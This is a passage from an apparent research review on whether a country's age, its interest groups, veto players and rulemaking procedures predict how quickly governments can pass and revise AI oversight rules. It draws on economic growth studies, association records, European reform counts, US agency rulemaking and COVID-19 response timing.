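Comparing income levels gives a better test. If an upheaval clears away coalitions and the benefit outweighs the destruction, the country should not only recover but eventually become richer than similar countries that escaped the upheaval. An economist made this comparison in 1992, and it contradicted the strong form of Olson's hypothesis, in which war and revolution bring a net benefit. A weaker form could still be true, in which coalitions slow growth but destroying them by war does more harm than good.

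West Germany's record also suggests that recovery explains much of the post-war pattern. West Germany was one of Olson's two main examples of renewal after defeat, but in Lane and Ersson's figures its growth averaged less than 3.3 per cent a year between 1961 and 1983. That put it in the slowest group, with Britain, Sweden, Switzerland and the United States, while Japan, Greece, Portugal, Spain and Turkey averaged more than 5 per cent. The period began only sixteen years after the war, which is early for new coalitions to have formed. Catch-up growth explains the timing more easily, because it ends once a country has caught up.

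Lane and Ersson also found that a country's growth varied much more from year to year than average growth varied between countries. Institutions that barely change cannot explain those yearly swings, which limits their use in forecasting. Even the averages were weakly related across decades, with a correlation of 0.52 between countries' average growth in 1961–70 and in 1971–83, so the earlier figures account for only about a quarter of the variation in the later ones. A country's degree of sclerosis should change little from one decade to the next, so even a perfect measure of it would leave most of the change in countries' relative growth unexplained.

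### Counting groups across countries

Years of stability measure how long interest groups have had to form, but not how many exist. Wilson, Coates and Heckelman (2011), in *Special-Interest Groups and Growth*, assembled counts of groups for 86 countries at two points in time, which gave 169 observations. Countries with more groups had slower growth in output, capital stock and productivity, the amount that an economy produces from given labour and capital. The productivity result bears most directly on Olson's claim about new technology.

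The main alternative explanation is wealth. Rich countries can support more associations, and they tend to grow more slowly because they have less catching up to do. Researchers must separate these effects statistically because they can't assign interest groups to countries at random.

Growth also seems to be steadier in countries with more interest groups. *Special-Interest Groups and Volatility* (Wilson, Coates and Heckelman, 2007) found this pattern across 108 countries. *Interest Groups and the "Rise and Decline" of Growth* (Heckelman and Wilson, 2014) found it again with a method designed to reduce the risk of confusing cause and effect. The 2014 paper suggests that interest groups may be one source of the economic stability of democracies.

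We would expect this if coalitions resist all sudden changes, including harmful ones. The same resistance could both delay corrections to AI rules and protect the rules from abrupt repeal. The studies measure swings in output, so they support either expectation only indirectly.

A different measure of age reverses Olson's result. The economists Bockstette, Chanda and Putterman measured how long each country's territory had been under some form of state, as described in Marginal Revolution's *How ancient is your state?* (2004). China ranked first and Zambia last, and older states tended to grow faster. The economists suggest that governments learn public administration by doing it, and that a long history of statehood may encourage bureaucratic discipline.

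Olson's theory counts a country's age from its last major upheaval, which makes China young because of its 1949 revolution. The two findings need not conflict. Lobbies and administrative experience may both build up over centuries, and a revolution may remove the lobbies while some of the experience survives. In an old country, entrenched lobbies would make AI oversight rules harder to change, but experienced officials would make them easier to write and enforce. A forecaster who includes a country's age in an equation without first deciding how to measure it could therefore find either a positive or a negative effect.

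### How good the proxies are

Pryor (1987), in *Testing Olson*, considered the choice of proxies a critical problem in tests of Olson's theory. Researchers need to measure both how strong a country's interest groups are and how encompassing they are, but union membership does not distinguish between them. A membership rate of 70 per cent could describe one encompassing federation or forty narrow craft unions. Pryor also criticised the selection of countries and the nature of the tests, and concluded that economists were "far from a satisfactory test" of Olson's ideas.

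Counts of groups have a similar weakness. Van Waarden and Unger, in *Interest Associations and Economic Growth*, use studies of business associations to argue that having more associations does not give them more political influence. A country with 500 rival trade bodies may be easier to govern than one where a single body represents all businesses. They also dispute Olson's assumption that selfish associations necessarily harm growth.

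Defenders of the theory reply that random error in a proxy pulls the estimate of b towards zero. If half the variation in a count of groups is noise, the estimated effect will be about half its true size. On this argument, a study that finds a significant effect with a poor proxy has probably understated it, and a study that finds no effect may have missed a real one because of measurement error.

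The reply holds only if the errors are random, and in this research they often are not. Richer countries probably keep better directories of associations, so a count of groups partly measures wealth. Olson's dates for the southern states partly measure poverty in 1940. Errors of this kind can exaggerate an effect, hide it, or create one where none exists.

Lane and Ersson also report a more basic complaint, that defenders can always save the theory by adding a special explanation for each case that doesn't fit. For example, they can call a fast-growing country's unions encompassing.

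### Two reviews of the evidence

Twenty-five years after Olson's book, Heckelman reviewed more than 50 works, including regressions and case studies, and concluded that they supported the theory "generally but certainly not universally". McLaughlin and Wong report that, of the 28 statistical studies in the review, 16 supported Olson, 5 gave mixed results and 7 gave no support. Heckelman found no sign that the results depended on the method, the type of journal or whether the researchers were American or European.

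Sixteen of the 28 studies support the theory, which is more than one would expect if it were false, because significant results in the predicted direction should then be rare. But the studies are not independent. Many use the same American states or the same rich countries over overlapping years, so a single coincidence, such as the rapid growth of the post-war South, can appear in several of them. Journals also tend to prefer to publish significant results. McLaughlin and Wong caution that all the studies in the tally are correlational.

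Hager (2020), in *Special Interest Groups and Growth*, asked why the results diverge. She used meta-regression, which treats the findings of earlier studies as data and tests whether features of a study, such as its method or sample, predict its results. She ran it on whole studies and on individual regression results. She concluded that Olson's theory is too comprehensive and complex for econometric methods to cover, and that a proper test would have to examine the institutions that complicate the relationship between interest groups and growth.

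Hager's conclusion weakens both the evidence against Olson's theory and the evidence for it. A regression that omits institutions may miss a real effect. And if a single number for age or unions cannot represent the theory, a negative b is weak evidence that Olson's mechanism produced it. Heckelman's tally is therefore better evidence that slow growth and interest groups often occur together than that accumulated groups cause slow growth.

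### What growth figures can tell a forecaster of AI rules

A growth regression cannot distinguish a paralysed government from a captured one. Suppose one old country takes ten years to legalise a new technology, and another passes a law within three months that protects existing firms from it. Both countries will probably grow more slowly as a result, and both will make b negative, even though their governments differ greatly in speed. Growth may also be slow because firms and workers resist new methods while the legislature works normally.

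McLaughlin and Wong's count of restrictions comes closer, but it measures how many rules a state has, not when the state made them. A state may have many rules because its legislators pass new ones quickly, which would be a sign of agility in AI oversight, or because they seldom repeal old ones, which would be a sign of sclerosis. Age is also a poor predictor of the number of restrictions. Together with a state's population and area at admission, it explains 15 per cent of the variation, so estimating each state's count from all three would reduce the typical error by only about 8 per cent.

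The timescales differ too. The effect Cole found took about eight years to develop fully, and most of the other studies average growth over a decade or more. An AI rule may need correcting within a year or two of its passage, and a slow economic drag visible only over decades is little help in predicting whether a particular parliament will correct the rule that quickly.

Among American states, the link between age and growth mostly disappears when researchers control for starting income or migration. The link between the number of groups and slower productivity growth is based on a wider range of countries and a more direct measure. A forecaster applying Olson's theory to AI oversight should therefore count the organised groups with a stake in a rule before considering the constitution's age. Testing that forecast would require replacing growth as the dependent variable with the months a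 government takes to pass or amend a rule, and including the number of veto players as an explanatory variable.

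## Do interest groups accumulate, and does war clear them away?

Researchers who use a country's age to explain its growth assume that interest groups accumulate in peaceful years, that upheaval destroys or weakens them, and that a country with more of them gives way to them more often. If any of these assumptions is wrong, a long unbroken history is a poor guide to how much organised resistance an AI law will meet. Historians can test the assumptions without growth figures because associations leave records of when they began, merged and closed.

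Van Waarden and Unger conducted the fullest test. They used data on 1,664 national trade associations founded in the Netherlands between 1880 and 1960, a survey of 352 business associations in nine countries, and a comparative study of how governments organised industry during the Second World War.

### Foundings, mergers and closures

The number of associations grew at first, even though many early ones soon failed. Foundings then levelled off. From 1950 to 1979, Americans founded between 210 and 279 national trade associations in each five-year period, and Canadians founded between 33 and 53. Closures in the United States caught up with foundings, and the American total settled at around 1,400.

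The number of trade unions peaked in Britain in 1920, in Sweden in 1931 and in the Netherlands in 1932, then fell. By 1985, Britain had 24.7 per cent as many unions as at its peak, Sweden 37.4 per cent and the Netherlands 68.4 per cent. Olson thought that established groups almost never dissolve. This was nearly true of Swedish unions, only 25 of which dissolved between 1892 and 1985, though mergers removed another 362. In Britain over the same period, more than 1,800 unions dissolved and mergers absorbed about 1,900.

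The surviving unions were much larger. The average British union had about 1,300 members in the 1890s and almost 27,000 in the early 1980s. These figures contradict Olson's claim that stable societies keep adding organisations, but they do not show that organised labour became weaker.

### What war did to associations

The German business associations in the nine-country survey were 67 years old on average in 1985. None could have been more than 40 if defeat had eliminated the country's existing associations in 1945.

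| Country | Average age of business associations in 1985 | Associations surveyed |
|---|---|---|
| West Germany | 67 | 43 |
| Austria | 64 | 17 |
| Switzerland | 64 | 53 |
| Britain | 58 | 34 |
| Sweden | 54 | 33 |
| Canada | 49 | 49 |
| Netherlands | 48 | 69 |
| Italy | 47 | 15 |
| Spain | 29 | 18 |

Associations in West Germany and Austria were older on average than those in Britain, Sweden and Canada, the reverse of what we would expect if war had cleared them away. The rest of the table is less damaging to Olson, because the Netherlands, Italy and Spain also had disrupted histories and their associations were young. Average age is also an ambiguous measure. New groups lower it, so a stable country that kept adding groups, as Olson expected, could have a low average. The full ranking is therefore weaker evidence against him than the German figure alone.

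Even the German figure depends on a choice about what counts as survival. The survey counted the years of an association's direct predecessors toward its age, so an association counts as old even if the Nazis dissolved it and its members refounded it after the war. This seems reasonable for testing Olson's theory, because he expected new groups to form slowly, whereas people who refound an association can reuse much of what they had before. Dutch businesses founded 503 national associations between 1945 and 1954, most of them continuations of pre-war bodies or of compulsory ones from the occupation. They founded only 30 in the five years after this rebuilding, which had taken about a decade.

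Van Waarden and Unger describe a "double break" in Germany and the Netherlands. The Nazis replaced voluntary associations with a compulsory system, and the end of the war destroyed that system, which partly restored the earlier pattern. German employers' associations and trade associations had to merge under the Nazis and separated again afterwards. Some compulsory bodies survived, such as the national organisation of German craft firms, which dates from 1933 and outlasted the postwar liberal reforms.

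War also created associations. Americans founded 173 national trade associations in 1915–19, compared with 96 in the previous five years. The number founded rose from 15 to 49 in Canada and from 100 to 279 in the Netherlands, which was neutral. Governments wanted industry bodies that could ration raw materials and certify exports, and often sponsored them. The predecessors of the main employers' federations in Britain, Germany and France all began at government request between 1916 and 1920. Olson assumed that groups form when their members overcome free riding, but here the state did much of the organising. A government that needs technical information from AI developers has a similar reason to sponsor an industry body, even if the country is young.

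The end of communism is a more recent test. Many Czech, Hungarian, Polish and Slovenian organisations from the communist period survived the transition, according to a conference paper by Labanino, Dobbins and Horváth (2020), *Explaining Interest Organization Population Density Across Public and Business Sector Domains*. Any study that dates these countries' interest groups from 1989 therefore understates the age of many of them.

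### Germany, Japan and Britain after 1945

Olson thought that dictatorship and occupation had cleared away the interest groups of Germany and Japan, while Britain kept the narrow unions and trade bodies it had built up since the Industrial Revolution. He added that the organisations that later emerged in the defeated countries were relatively encompassing, meaning that each represented a broad section of society. In Japan, the American-led occupation also broke up the zaibatsu, the family-controlled conglomerates that had dominated industry, although many of their firms regrouped in the 1950s.

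Van Waarden and Unger's growth figures for West Germany and Britain show how large the post-war difference was, and how long it lasted.

| Period | West Germany, growth per year | Britain, growth per year | German lead in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1938–48 | −6.2% | 1.5% | −7.7 |
| 1948–58 | 7.3% | 2.4% | 4.9 |
| 1958–73 | 4.7% | 3.3% | 1.4 |
| 1973–81 | 1.9% | 0.6% | 1.3 |
| 1981–94 | 2.2% | 2.1% | 0.1 |

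German output fell by more than 40 per cent between 1938 and 1948, so much of the growth in the following decade was probably recovery. Olson (1986), in *An Appreciation of the Tests and Criticisms*, explained the later slowdown differently, attributing most of the rise in West German unemployment since the 1950s to firms and unions regaining control of their markets.

The rapid return of German associations makes this explanation more plausible in one respect, because sclerosis could then set in within a couple of decades. But it also means that West Germany had hardly any time without associations and grew fastest while they were re-forming.

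War may have mattered more by reorganising interest groups than by clearing them away. Germany had eight national union federations in 1933 and four in 1950, and over roughly the same period the largest federation's share of union members rose from 67 to 92 per cent. Austria went from three federations to one. Van Waarden and Unger point out that Olson's theory has trouble explaining this. If groups form slowly, and large ones most slowly, encompassing organisations should appear in the countries with the longest peace. In Germany, the Nazis had destroyed the old divided unions, so organisers could build unified ones. An upheaval may therefore help a country by changing the structure of its groups, even if it does not reduce their power.

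Britain is an awkward example too. Its unions fell in number by three-quarters between 1920 and 1985, a period that includes the decades of slow growth Olson wanted to explain. Its relative recovery came without defeat or occupation. The journalist David Leonhardt credits part of it to Margaret Thatcher, whom voters elected in 1979 after a winter of strikes, and notes that Britain outgrew both Germany and Japan over the next thirty years. He considers this support for Olson because her government weakened organised interests. The recovery supports the claim that weakening them can help, but an observer in 1978 who looked only at Britain's long unbroken history would have predicted further decline.

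Kenworthy, in *Are Interest Groups the Source of Our Economic Woes?*, replied to Leonhardt by comparing twenty rich countries since 1973. He adjusted their growth for catch-up and plotted it against the time since each country's last major disruption. He counted the reforms of Thatcher, Ronald Reagan and New Zealand's governments of the late 1980s as disruptions, which was generous to Olson's theory, but still found no link. Union membership showed no link with growth either. Twenty countries are too few to rule out a modest effect. *State Development, Institutional Flexibility and Long-Run Economic Growth* (Butler 2013) followed fifteen developed countries from 1880 to 2008 and reached a conclusion more favourable to Olson.

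### What limits the number of groups

Old democracies tend to be rich, so either their age or their wealth could explain why they have many interest groups. Bischoff (2003), in *Determinants of the Increase in the Number of Interest Groups*, tried to separate the two explanations using data from 21 OECD countries. He found that economic development had a significant positive effect on the number of groups, but the length of political stability had no significant effect.

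*Determinants of Interest Group Formation* (Wilson, Coates and Heckelman, 2007) found the opposite result on stability, using panel data, which follow countries over time. Stability contributed to group formation, along with development, the political system, and the country's size and diversity. Bischoff used a cross-section of only 21 countries, which could easily miss a moderate effect. Both studies link development to group formation, so a researcher who uses age as a proxy for groups without controlling for wealth will partly be measuring wealth.

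The political scientists Virginia Gray and David Lowery offer a more fundamental alternative, borrowed from population biology. A forest can support only so many animals of one kind, a limit that biologists call its carrying capacity. In *The Population Ecology of Interest Representation*, Gray and Lowery argue that a political system likewise limits how many interest organisations can survive in it. Olson's theory has no such limit. He wrote that organisations with selective incentives in stable societies "normally survive indefinitely", and in his theory a group that solves its own free-rider problem does not make it harder for others to survive.

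Lowery and Gray (1997), in *How some rules just don't matter*, use the example of a widget maker to explain why the number of interest groups has a ceiling. The firm may join a chamber of commerce, a manufacturers' association and a widget producers' association, but it would gain little more from joining one for left-handed widgets. As the field becomes crowded, groups compete for the same members and money. Lowery and Gray found that American groups kept forming at a steady rate, but their death rate rose sharply with crowding.

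They tested the account with the number of organisations registered to lobby in each American state in 1990. The size of a state's economy and the closeness of competition between its parties explained about three-quarters of the variation among 49 states. States with larger economies had more groups, but not proportionately more. Close competition also increased the number, presumably because organisations have more to gain or lose when control of the government may change. The strictness of a state's registration law made little difference, so the counts do not seem to be an artefact of registration rules.

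Florida was the exception, with twice as many registered organisations as any other state by 1990. Including it reduces the share of variation explained to half. Lowery and Gray think the surge was a response to a short-lived sales tax on services, which would mean that one controversial bill can bring out more lobbyists than decades of stability.

The average state had 196 registered organisations in 1975 and 587 in 1990. Olson might call this accumulation, though the number grew too fast for the states' age to explain. A state that was 150 years old in 1975 was only 10 per cent older in 1990, while the average number of registrations had tripled. About half of the organisations registered in 1990 were single institutions, with no members to organise. A large AI developer that lobbies in its own name would count as one of these.

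In a later paper, *The Construction of Interest Communities*, the same researchers, Lowery, Gray and Monogan, warn against reading too much into such counts. They show that data which support Olson's account will nearly always support the population ecologists' account too. For example, if 20 of the 100 hospitals in a small state lobby, and 100 of the 1,000 in a large one, Olson would say that the share fell from 20 to 10 per cent because free riding is worse in larger groups. Population ecologists would say that the number of lobbying hospitals grew more slowly than the total because the field became crowded.

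Under both accounts, groups must rebuild after a devastating war. Olson thought this took about a century, but Lowery and colleagues report that interest systems fill up far more quickly, and they conclude that differences in stability don't matter in practice among stable democracies. Their evidence comes mainly from American states, which have similar constitutions. Berkhout, in *Do Institutions Shape the Number of Interest Organizations?*, observed that nobody had tested the model by comparing countries, so national institutions could still matter.

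Interest group formation varies by industry as well as by country. *Industry characteristics and interest group formation* (1991) examined 75 industrial sectors in ten countries and found that group formation was related to how concentrated an industry was and how much of its output households bought. Two countries of the same age could therefore face different lobbies on AI if one has several large developers and the other has none.

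### Olson's replies

Olson could accept that mergers reduced the number of groups and still defend his theory. A merged group may be more encompassing, and so bear more of the harm it causes. In his 1986 reply to critics, Olson stressed that how encompassing a group is depends on its members' share of the country's income-earning capacity, not on how many members it has. On this view, a fall in the number of unions could be a good sign.

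British mergers did not create unions nearly large enough for Olson's defence to apply. A union of a million members in 1985 would have had about 4 per cent of the workforce. If its members also earned about 4 per cent of national income, they would gain from a measure that cost the country up to 25 times what it brought them. For a union whose members earned 1 per cent, the limit would be 100 times. The larger union therefore has somewhat better incentives, but it also has more power to get what it wants. The post-war German and Austrian federations are better candidates for Olson's defence.

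Even an encompassing organisation may not behave like one. Olson gives the example of a national union whose car workers could win unusually high wages from a profitable industry. The membership as a whole would lose because car firms would hire fewer people, but the car workers would press their leaders to allow the higher wages. He also cites a Swedish economist's claim that Sweden's main union federation backed shipbuilding subsidies to please its shipyard members. Rasch and Sørensen (1986) similarly argue in *Organizational Behavior and Economic Growth* that encompassing organisations may face free-rider problems with one another.

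Olson thought large political parties were more durable in this respect, at least under electoral rules that reward a majority, because every faction loses when the party loses. He used this argument to reconcile his theory with Gustafsson's finding that a political party had done more than the interest groups to produce Sweden's efficient policies.

Union records give some support to the idea that encompassing organisations break down over time. Between 1945 and 1985, the largest federation's share of union members fell from 82 to 60 per cent in Sweden, from 100 to 67 per cent in Norway and from 95 to 70 per cent in Denmark, mostly because white-collar workers and professionals formed their own federations. Long peace may therefore make a country's groups narrower without making them more numerous, in which case part of Olson's argument would still hold. In Austria, however, the single post-war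 federation still had every union member in 1985.

His other reply is that influence matters more than numbers. Van Waarden and Unger agree, but think influence often falls as groups multiply. Early American regulators such as the Interstate Commerce Commission, which oversaw the railways, typically dealt with one industry and one dominant lobby, and were prone to capture. The Environmental Protection Agency dealt with many industries as well as environmentalists and unions, and kept more independence by balancing them against one another. An AI regulator that deals mainly with a few model developers would be in a similar position to the railway commission, while one whose rules also affect banks, hospitals and publishers could act more independently but would have more parties to consult.

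Having many interest groups may still slow change. Heckelman and Wilson (2016), in *Interest Groups, Democracy, and Policy Volatility*, found that more interest groups were associated with more stable policy on some measures, and that the effect depended on how polarised the society was. Policy stability is more closely related to how quickly oversight can adapt than any measure of economic growth is, although stability can preserve good rules as well as bad ones.

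Associations can also make regulation work. Around 1900, Dutch manufacturers mixed so much margarine into butter that exports collapsed. Honest producers formed associations that set quality standards and boycotted unreliable merchants, but free riders undermined the scheme until the state required an official mark for export. The associations continued to run the scheme. Van Waarden and Unger think this role is less common in the United States, where competition law and mutual distrust limit trade associations mostly to lobbying. An old association may therefore delay an AI rule in one country and help enforce one in another.

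### Age as a measure of coalition strength

Whether a country's age is a useful measure depends largely on how quickly groups return after an upheaval. Suppose an upheaval removes all of them, and each year afterwards the country regains a fixed share of the groups it still lacks. The table compares a fast rate of return with a slow one closer to Olson's expectations. About 37 years have passed since communism ended in central Europe, and 81 since 1945.

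| Years since the upheaval | Groups restored at 10% of the shortfall a year | Groups restored at 2% of the shortfall a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 18% |
| 37 | 98% | 53% |
| 81 | over 99% | 81% |
| 200 | over 99% | 98% |

Age would distinguish Poland, Germany and a country with two centuries of peace from one another only at the slow rate. The fast rate better fits the Dutch associations that reappeared within about ten years and the tripling of American registrations in fifteen. The table also exaggerates the value of age because it assumes that upheaval clears away every interest group, which neither the Second World War nor the end of communism did.

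A country's age is therefore a poor measure of coalition strength among today's established democracies, and it cannot justify forecasting that Germany or Japan will revise AI rules faster than Britain. Age might still help with a country that has just emerged from an upheaval, if the forecaster first checks which organisations survived. Elsewhere, forecasters would learn more from the share of national income that the affected groups represent, and from whether the regulator faces one dominant lobby or several that disagree.

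## How fast governments make laws, write regulations and meet emergencies

Growth figures and trade association records are only indirect evidence of how quickly a government can act. Other researchers have measured government action directly, by counting the reforms that cabinets introduce, timing how long agencies take to write regulations, and recording the day in 2020 when each country closed its schools. Many of them wanted to test Tsebelis's theory of veto players. Few looked at a country's age or its interest groups, so their results are only loosely relevant to Olson's theory.

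### Laws and reforms

Tsebelis (1999), in *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies*, tested his own theory on laws and decrees about working time and working conditions in fifteen West European countries between 1981 and 1991. He expected a coalition to pass fewer significant laws the further apart its parties were, and a government to pass more the longer it lasted and the more it differed from the previous one. The evidence supported these predictions but included only 75 laws, about one per country every two years.

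Samples in this field are small because the theory is about changes in policy, most laws change very little, and somebody has to pick out the important ones by hand. *Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe* (Angelova, Bäck and colleagues, 2017) describes several later tests, with mixed results. Conley and Bekafigo found only a marginal effect of ideological distance on significant Irish bills between 1949 and 2000. Boockmann found no effect when he studied how 17 democracies ratified 52 international labour conventions.

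Angelova and her colleagues then ran a much larger test. They extracted about 5,600 reform measures from more than 1,000 country reports by the Economist Intelligence Unit, which informs businesses about policy changes, and over 200 by the OECD. The measures covered social, labour, tax and economic policy in 13 West European countries from the mid-1980s to the mid-2000s. The researchers counted each concrete measure separately, even when several came in one bill. For example, one sentence about Germany's "Hartz" labour reforms yielded two measures: a subsidy for hiring older unemployed people and looser employment protection for them. Countries averaged about 18 measures a year, and the highest count was 52.

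Across all governments, the distance between the coalition parties made no difference to the number of reforms. But in minimal winning cabinets, which are coalitions that would lose their majority if any one party left, the predicted number of reforms fell from about 21 a year when the parties agreed to about 14 when they were as far apart as any in the data. The table gives the main estimates. "Far" and "close" mean near the top and bottom of the observed range.

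| Circumstance | Reforms in a year |
|---|---|
| National output falls over the year | 21 to 26 per cent more |
| The government's ideology is far from its predecessors' rather than close | about 25 per cent more |
| The parties in a minimal winning cabinet are far apart rather than close | about 32 per cent fewer |
| The parties in any other kind of cabinet are far apart | no clear effect |
| A parliamentary election takes place | about 20 per cent fewer |
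| Each extra year before the next scheduled election | about 9 per cent more |

There are good grounds for limiting the theory to one type of cabinet. Tsebelis's own data had shown the same pattern eighteen years earlier, and other cabinets differ in whose votes they need. A minority government needs votes from opposition parties, which a count of cabinet parties leaves out. An oversized coalition includes at least one party whose votes it doesn't need, so that party may be unable to block a law. Tsebelis had argued that all cabinet parties hold a veto in practice, because ignoring a partner is politically damaging, but the larger dataset gives little support to that view.

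Even where the theory works, it adds little to a forecast. The study's best model accounts for about 31 per cent of the variation in the number of reforms, compared with 30 per cent for a model with only the economy, the government's distance from its predecessors and the control variables. The electoral calendar is at least as useful and is easy to look up. Together, the last two rows of the table imply about 60 per cent more reforms in a year when a government has four years left than in an election year with one year left.

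The study's design also limits its use to a forecaster who wants to rank countries. Its main models compare each country with itself over time, so they cannot measure the effect of anything that stays the same within a country, including most of its constitution. The results suggest when Germany is likely to reform more than usual, but not whether it reforms faster than Britain. Because all countries age at the same rate, these models also could not have detected Olson's effect.

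The finding on recessions supports an old idea among economists that governments reform when things go badly wrong. Drazen and Easterly had tested the idea earlier and insisted that times must become very bad, not merely bad. Angelova and colleagues therefore counted a year as a recession only if output fell over the whole year, as it did in about 8 per cent of their observations. The reforms they studied all concerned economic and social policy, where a recession is an obvious reason to act. A recession would give no reason to amend a rule on testing AI models, and might well push such a rule down the agenda. The equivalent crisis for AI would be a serious accident or misuse.

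Political distance also needs care when applied to AI. The researchers used election manifestos to place parties on a left–right scale of economic and social policy. Two parties may be closer together or further apart on AI issues, such as copyright or facial recognition, than they are on taxes. A forecaster who used the scale for AI would be assuming that AI divides parties in the same way as economic and social policy does.

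A count of reforms measures how much a government does in a year, not how long each reform takes. Däubler, in *Veto Players and Welfare State Change* (2008), timed individual bills on social benefits in Belgium, Germany and Britain from the late 1980s to the early 2000s. Bills from the governing parties' members of parliament took longer when the coalition had more parties, when those parties were further apart politically, or when the opposition controlled a second chamber whose approval the bill needed. None of these factors delayed bills from the cabinet, about 96 per cent of which passed.

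Däubler's explanation is that cabinets settle their disagreements before they send a bill to parliament, and plan around a hostile second chamber. The vetoes may therefore cause just as much delay, but before there is a bill to time. About 62 per cent of the new laws in his data began as cabinet bills. If AI statutes follow the same route, a researcher who timed them from first reading to final vote would miss much of the bargaining, and might conclude that coalitions make no difference.

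### American regulations

Callander and Krehbiel argued that a legislature that cannot agree on a new statute may leave an agency to keep the old one current. This helps only if the agency can write rules quickly. In the United States, an agency usually has to publish a proposed rule, invite public comments, and then issue a final rule with an explanation, a procedure known as notice and comment. Many American legal scholars believe this procedure has ossified. They say courts, Congress and the White House have each added demands for analysis and justification, until agencies take years to issue an important rule or look for ways to avoid issuing one. Some critics have proposed ending court review of agency rules altogether, so it matters whether the procedure has in fact ossified.

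*Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) compared the rules the Interior Department proposed and issued between 1950 and 1975 with those from 1976 to 1990, when rulemaking had supposedly slowed, or ossified. The average time from proposal to final rule differed only slightly between the two periods. The department finished most of its rules within a year and the vast majority within two, and it was still issuing historically large numbers of them. An earlier study by the same researchers, of rules from across the federal government between 1983 and 2006, also found little evidence of ossification.

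Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, objected that they had started measuring too late, at the proposal. Courts throw out a final rule if the proposal did not foreshadow it, or if the agency did not disclose the studies it relied on. An agency therefore does most of its work before it proposes anything. Wagner, Barnes and Peters, whom Pierce cites, traced ninety Environmental Protection Agency rulemakings and found that they averaged about four years before the proposal and one and a half years after it. At that ratio, a rule that took two years from proposal to final version would have taken more than seven years in all.

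The calculation probably exaggerates the delay at the Interior Department. The ninety rules limited toxic air pollution, which is technically difficult and expensive for industry. Pierce says the great majority of federal rules are uncontroversial and agencies can issue them quickly. If so, most of the Interior Department's rules should have taken much less than four years to prepare.

Pierce's more persuasive objection is that averages hide the rules that matter most. He thinks ossification mainly affects the rules that the White House calls economically significant, and there are only about a hundred of these a year. The Interior Department's figures contain thousands of ordinary rules, so severe delays in a few large ones would barely move the average. He also disputes the use of 1975 as the dividing line. He says courts had begun to burden rulemaking well before then, and two Supreme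 Court decisions, in 1973 and 1978, partly eased that burden. A comparison of the years before and after 1975 could then show no change even if rulemaking was too slow throughout.

Pierce suggests judging whether rulemaking is too slow by the deadlines that Congress writes into statutes. A 1985 study found that the Environmental Protection Agency had met only 17 per cent of the 328 rulemaking deadlines in the Clean Air Act. He adds that the people who know particular agencies best almost all regard ossification as a serious problem. Both kinds of evidence show that important rules arrive late, but they are weaker evidence of why. Congress can set deadlines that an agency doesn't have enough staff to meet, and experts may remember a difficult rule that took years better than the many that went through without trouble.

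Pierce concedes that nobody had yet systematically studied how long major rules take from start to finish. Until someone does, the two sides could both be right. American agencies seem able to issue routine rules within a year or two, while a contested rule with large costs may take five years or more.

The requirement that a proposal foreshadow the final rule causes particular problems for AI regulation. Suppose an agency proposes a test for advanced models, and developers release a new kind of system while the public is still commenting. If the agency rewrites the test to cover the new system, a court may find that the proposal gave no warning of the change. To avoid that risk, the agency can issue the outdated test or publish a new proposal and restart the comment period. A procedure that causes little trouble in a slow-moving industry could therefore cause repeated delays in a fast-moving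 one, even if officials and judges behaved the same way in both.

Agencies also choose their pace. The political scientist Rachel Potter has argued that they time rules strategically, moving quickly when the president, Congress and the courts are likely to be sympathetic and holding rules back when they are not. A rule that took four years may have needed only two, with officials waiting out the rest for a better moment. The time a rule takes therefore reflects an agency's political judgement as well as its capacity to act. A slow AI rule from an agency facing a hostile Congress would be poor evidence that the agency lacks staff or has ossified procedures.

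Speed can have a price, since faster rules appear more likely to be overturned in court. Part of this may be coincidence, if agencies hurry the same controversial rules that opponents are most likely to challenge. But a hurried agency also has less time to assemble the evidence that judges demand. Suppose it needs T years to write a rule, a court takes L years to strike down a defective one, and each attempt has a probability p of surviving. On average the agency fails (1 − p)/p times before it succeeds, so the average wait for a rule that lasts is

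T + (T + L) × (1 − p)/p

Suppose each rule that fails adds a year before the agency can start again. If a careful rule takes four years to write and survives 90 per cent of the time, the average wait for a lasting rule is about 4.6 years. A hasty rule that takes two years to write shortens that wait only if it survives more than 54 per cent of the time. At 50 per cent the average wait is 5 years, and at 30 per cent it is 9. This calculation leaves out any good the hasty rule does while in force and the cost to firms of building compliance teams for a rule that does not last. A measure of oversight agility that counted only the days to a rule's publication would reward an agency for issuing such rules.

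Agencies can move far faster when the law lets them skip these steps. In the 2008 financial crisis, the US Treasury and the Federal Reserve did not think they could act in time under the usual procedures. According to Pierce, they found and used statutes that Congress had passed long before the crisis, which gave them relevant powers without mandatory procedures or court review.

### The first months of COVID-19

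The pandemic let researchers compare governments unusually well, because nearly all of them faced the same threat within a few weeks. A team at Oxford recorded each country's school closures, travel bans, stay-at-home orders and economic support day by day. Most studies using these records compare democracies with autocracies. Autocracies generally have fewer veto players, so if vetoes slow governments in an emergency, autocracies should have acted first.

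Piazza and Stronko (2020), in *Democrats, Authoritarians, and the Coronavirus*, found that the strictest coronavirus policies came five to six days later in countries that Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights, classes as "free". Those policies were no more or less strict than elsewhere. But Wehner and Hallerberg (2025), in *Regimes, leaders, and lockdowns*, studied 188 countries and found that democracies locked down faster. Whether leaders were scientists, women or populists made little difference. Countries with a doctor as health minister were less likely to lock down, perhaps because the doctor's presence made it easier for a hesitant leader to justify not doing so.

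An event-history analysis of 186 countries supported neither side. It found almost no difference in speed between types of regime across 3,696 versions of the analysis, which used different measures, definitions of democracy and control variables. The method estimates the chance, on each day, that a government that has not yet acted will do so. It can therefore include governments that never acted, which would be left out of an average of the days taken to act. Without control variables, autocracies seemed slower to pass economic stimulus packages, but the gap disappeared after controlling for factors such as wealth, population and region.

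Sorsa and Kivikoski (2023), in *COVID-19 and democracy*, reviewed research from the first two years of the pandemic and also found conflicting results on timing. One reason is that almost every study defined "speed" differently. Chiplunkar and Das, for example, compared how strict governments were before and after their first case and got a different answer for each period.

| What the researchers measured | Countries | Result |
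|---|---|---|
| Days from the 100th reported case to the strictest policy so far | 121 | Free countries slower |
| Days from the World Health Organization's emergency declaration to each of eleven measures | 186 | Almost no difference |
| Days from the first confirmed case to a strict isolation measure | 168 | No major difference |
| Strictness before and after the first case | 125 | Non-democracies stricter before it, but democracies closed the gap in containment within a week |
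| Rate at which restrictions tightened | 152 | No significant difference |

The definition of speed can change which country counts as faster. Suppose two countries have their 100th case on the same day. The first has already closed its schools and keeps adding restrictions for another 30 days. The second does nothing for 10 days and then imposes a single lockdown. The first country was more than 10 days faster to impose any restriction, but 20 days slower to reach its strictest policy.

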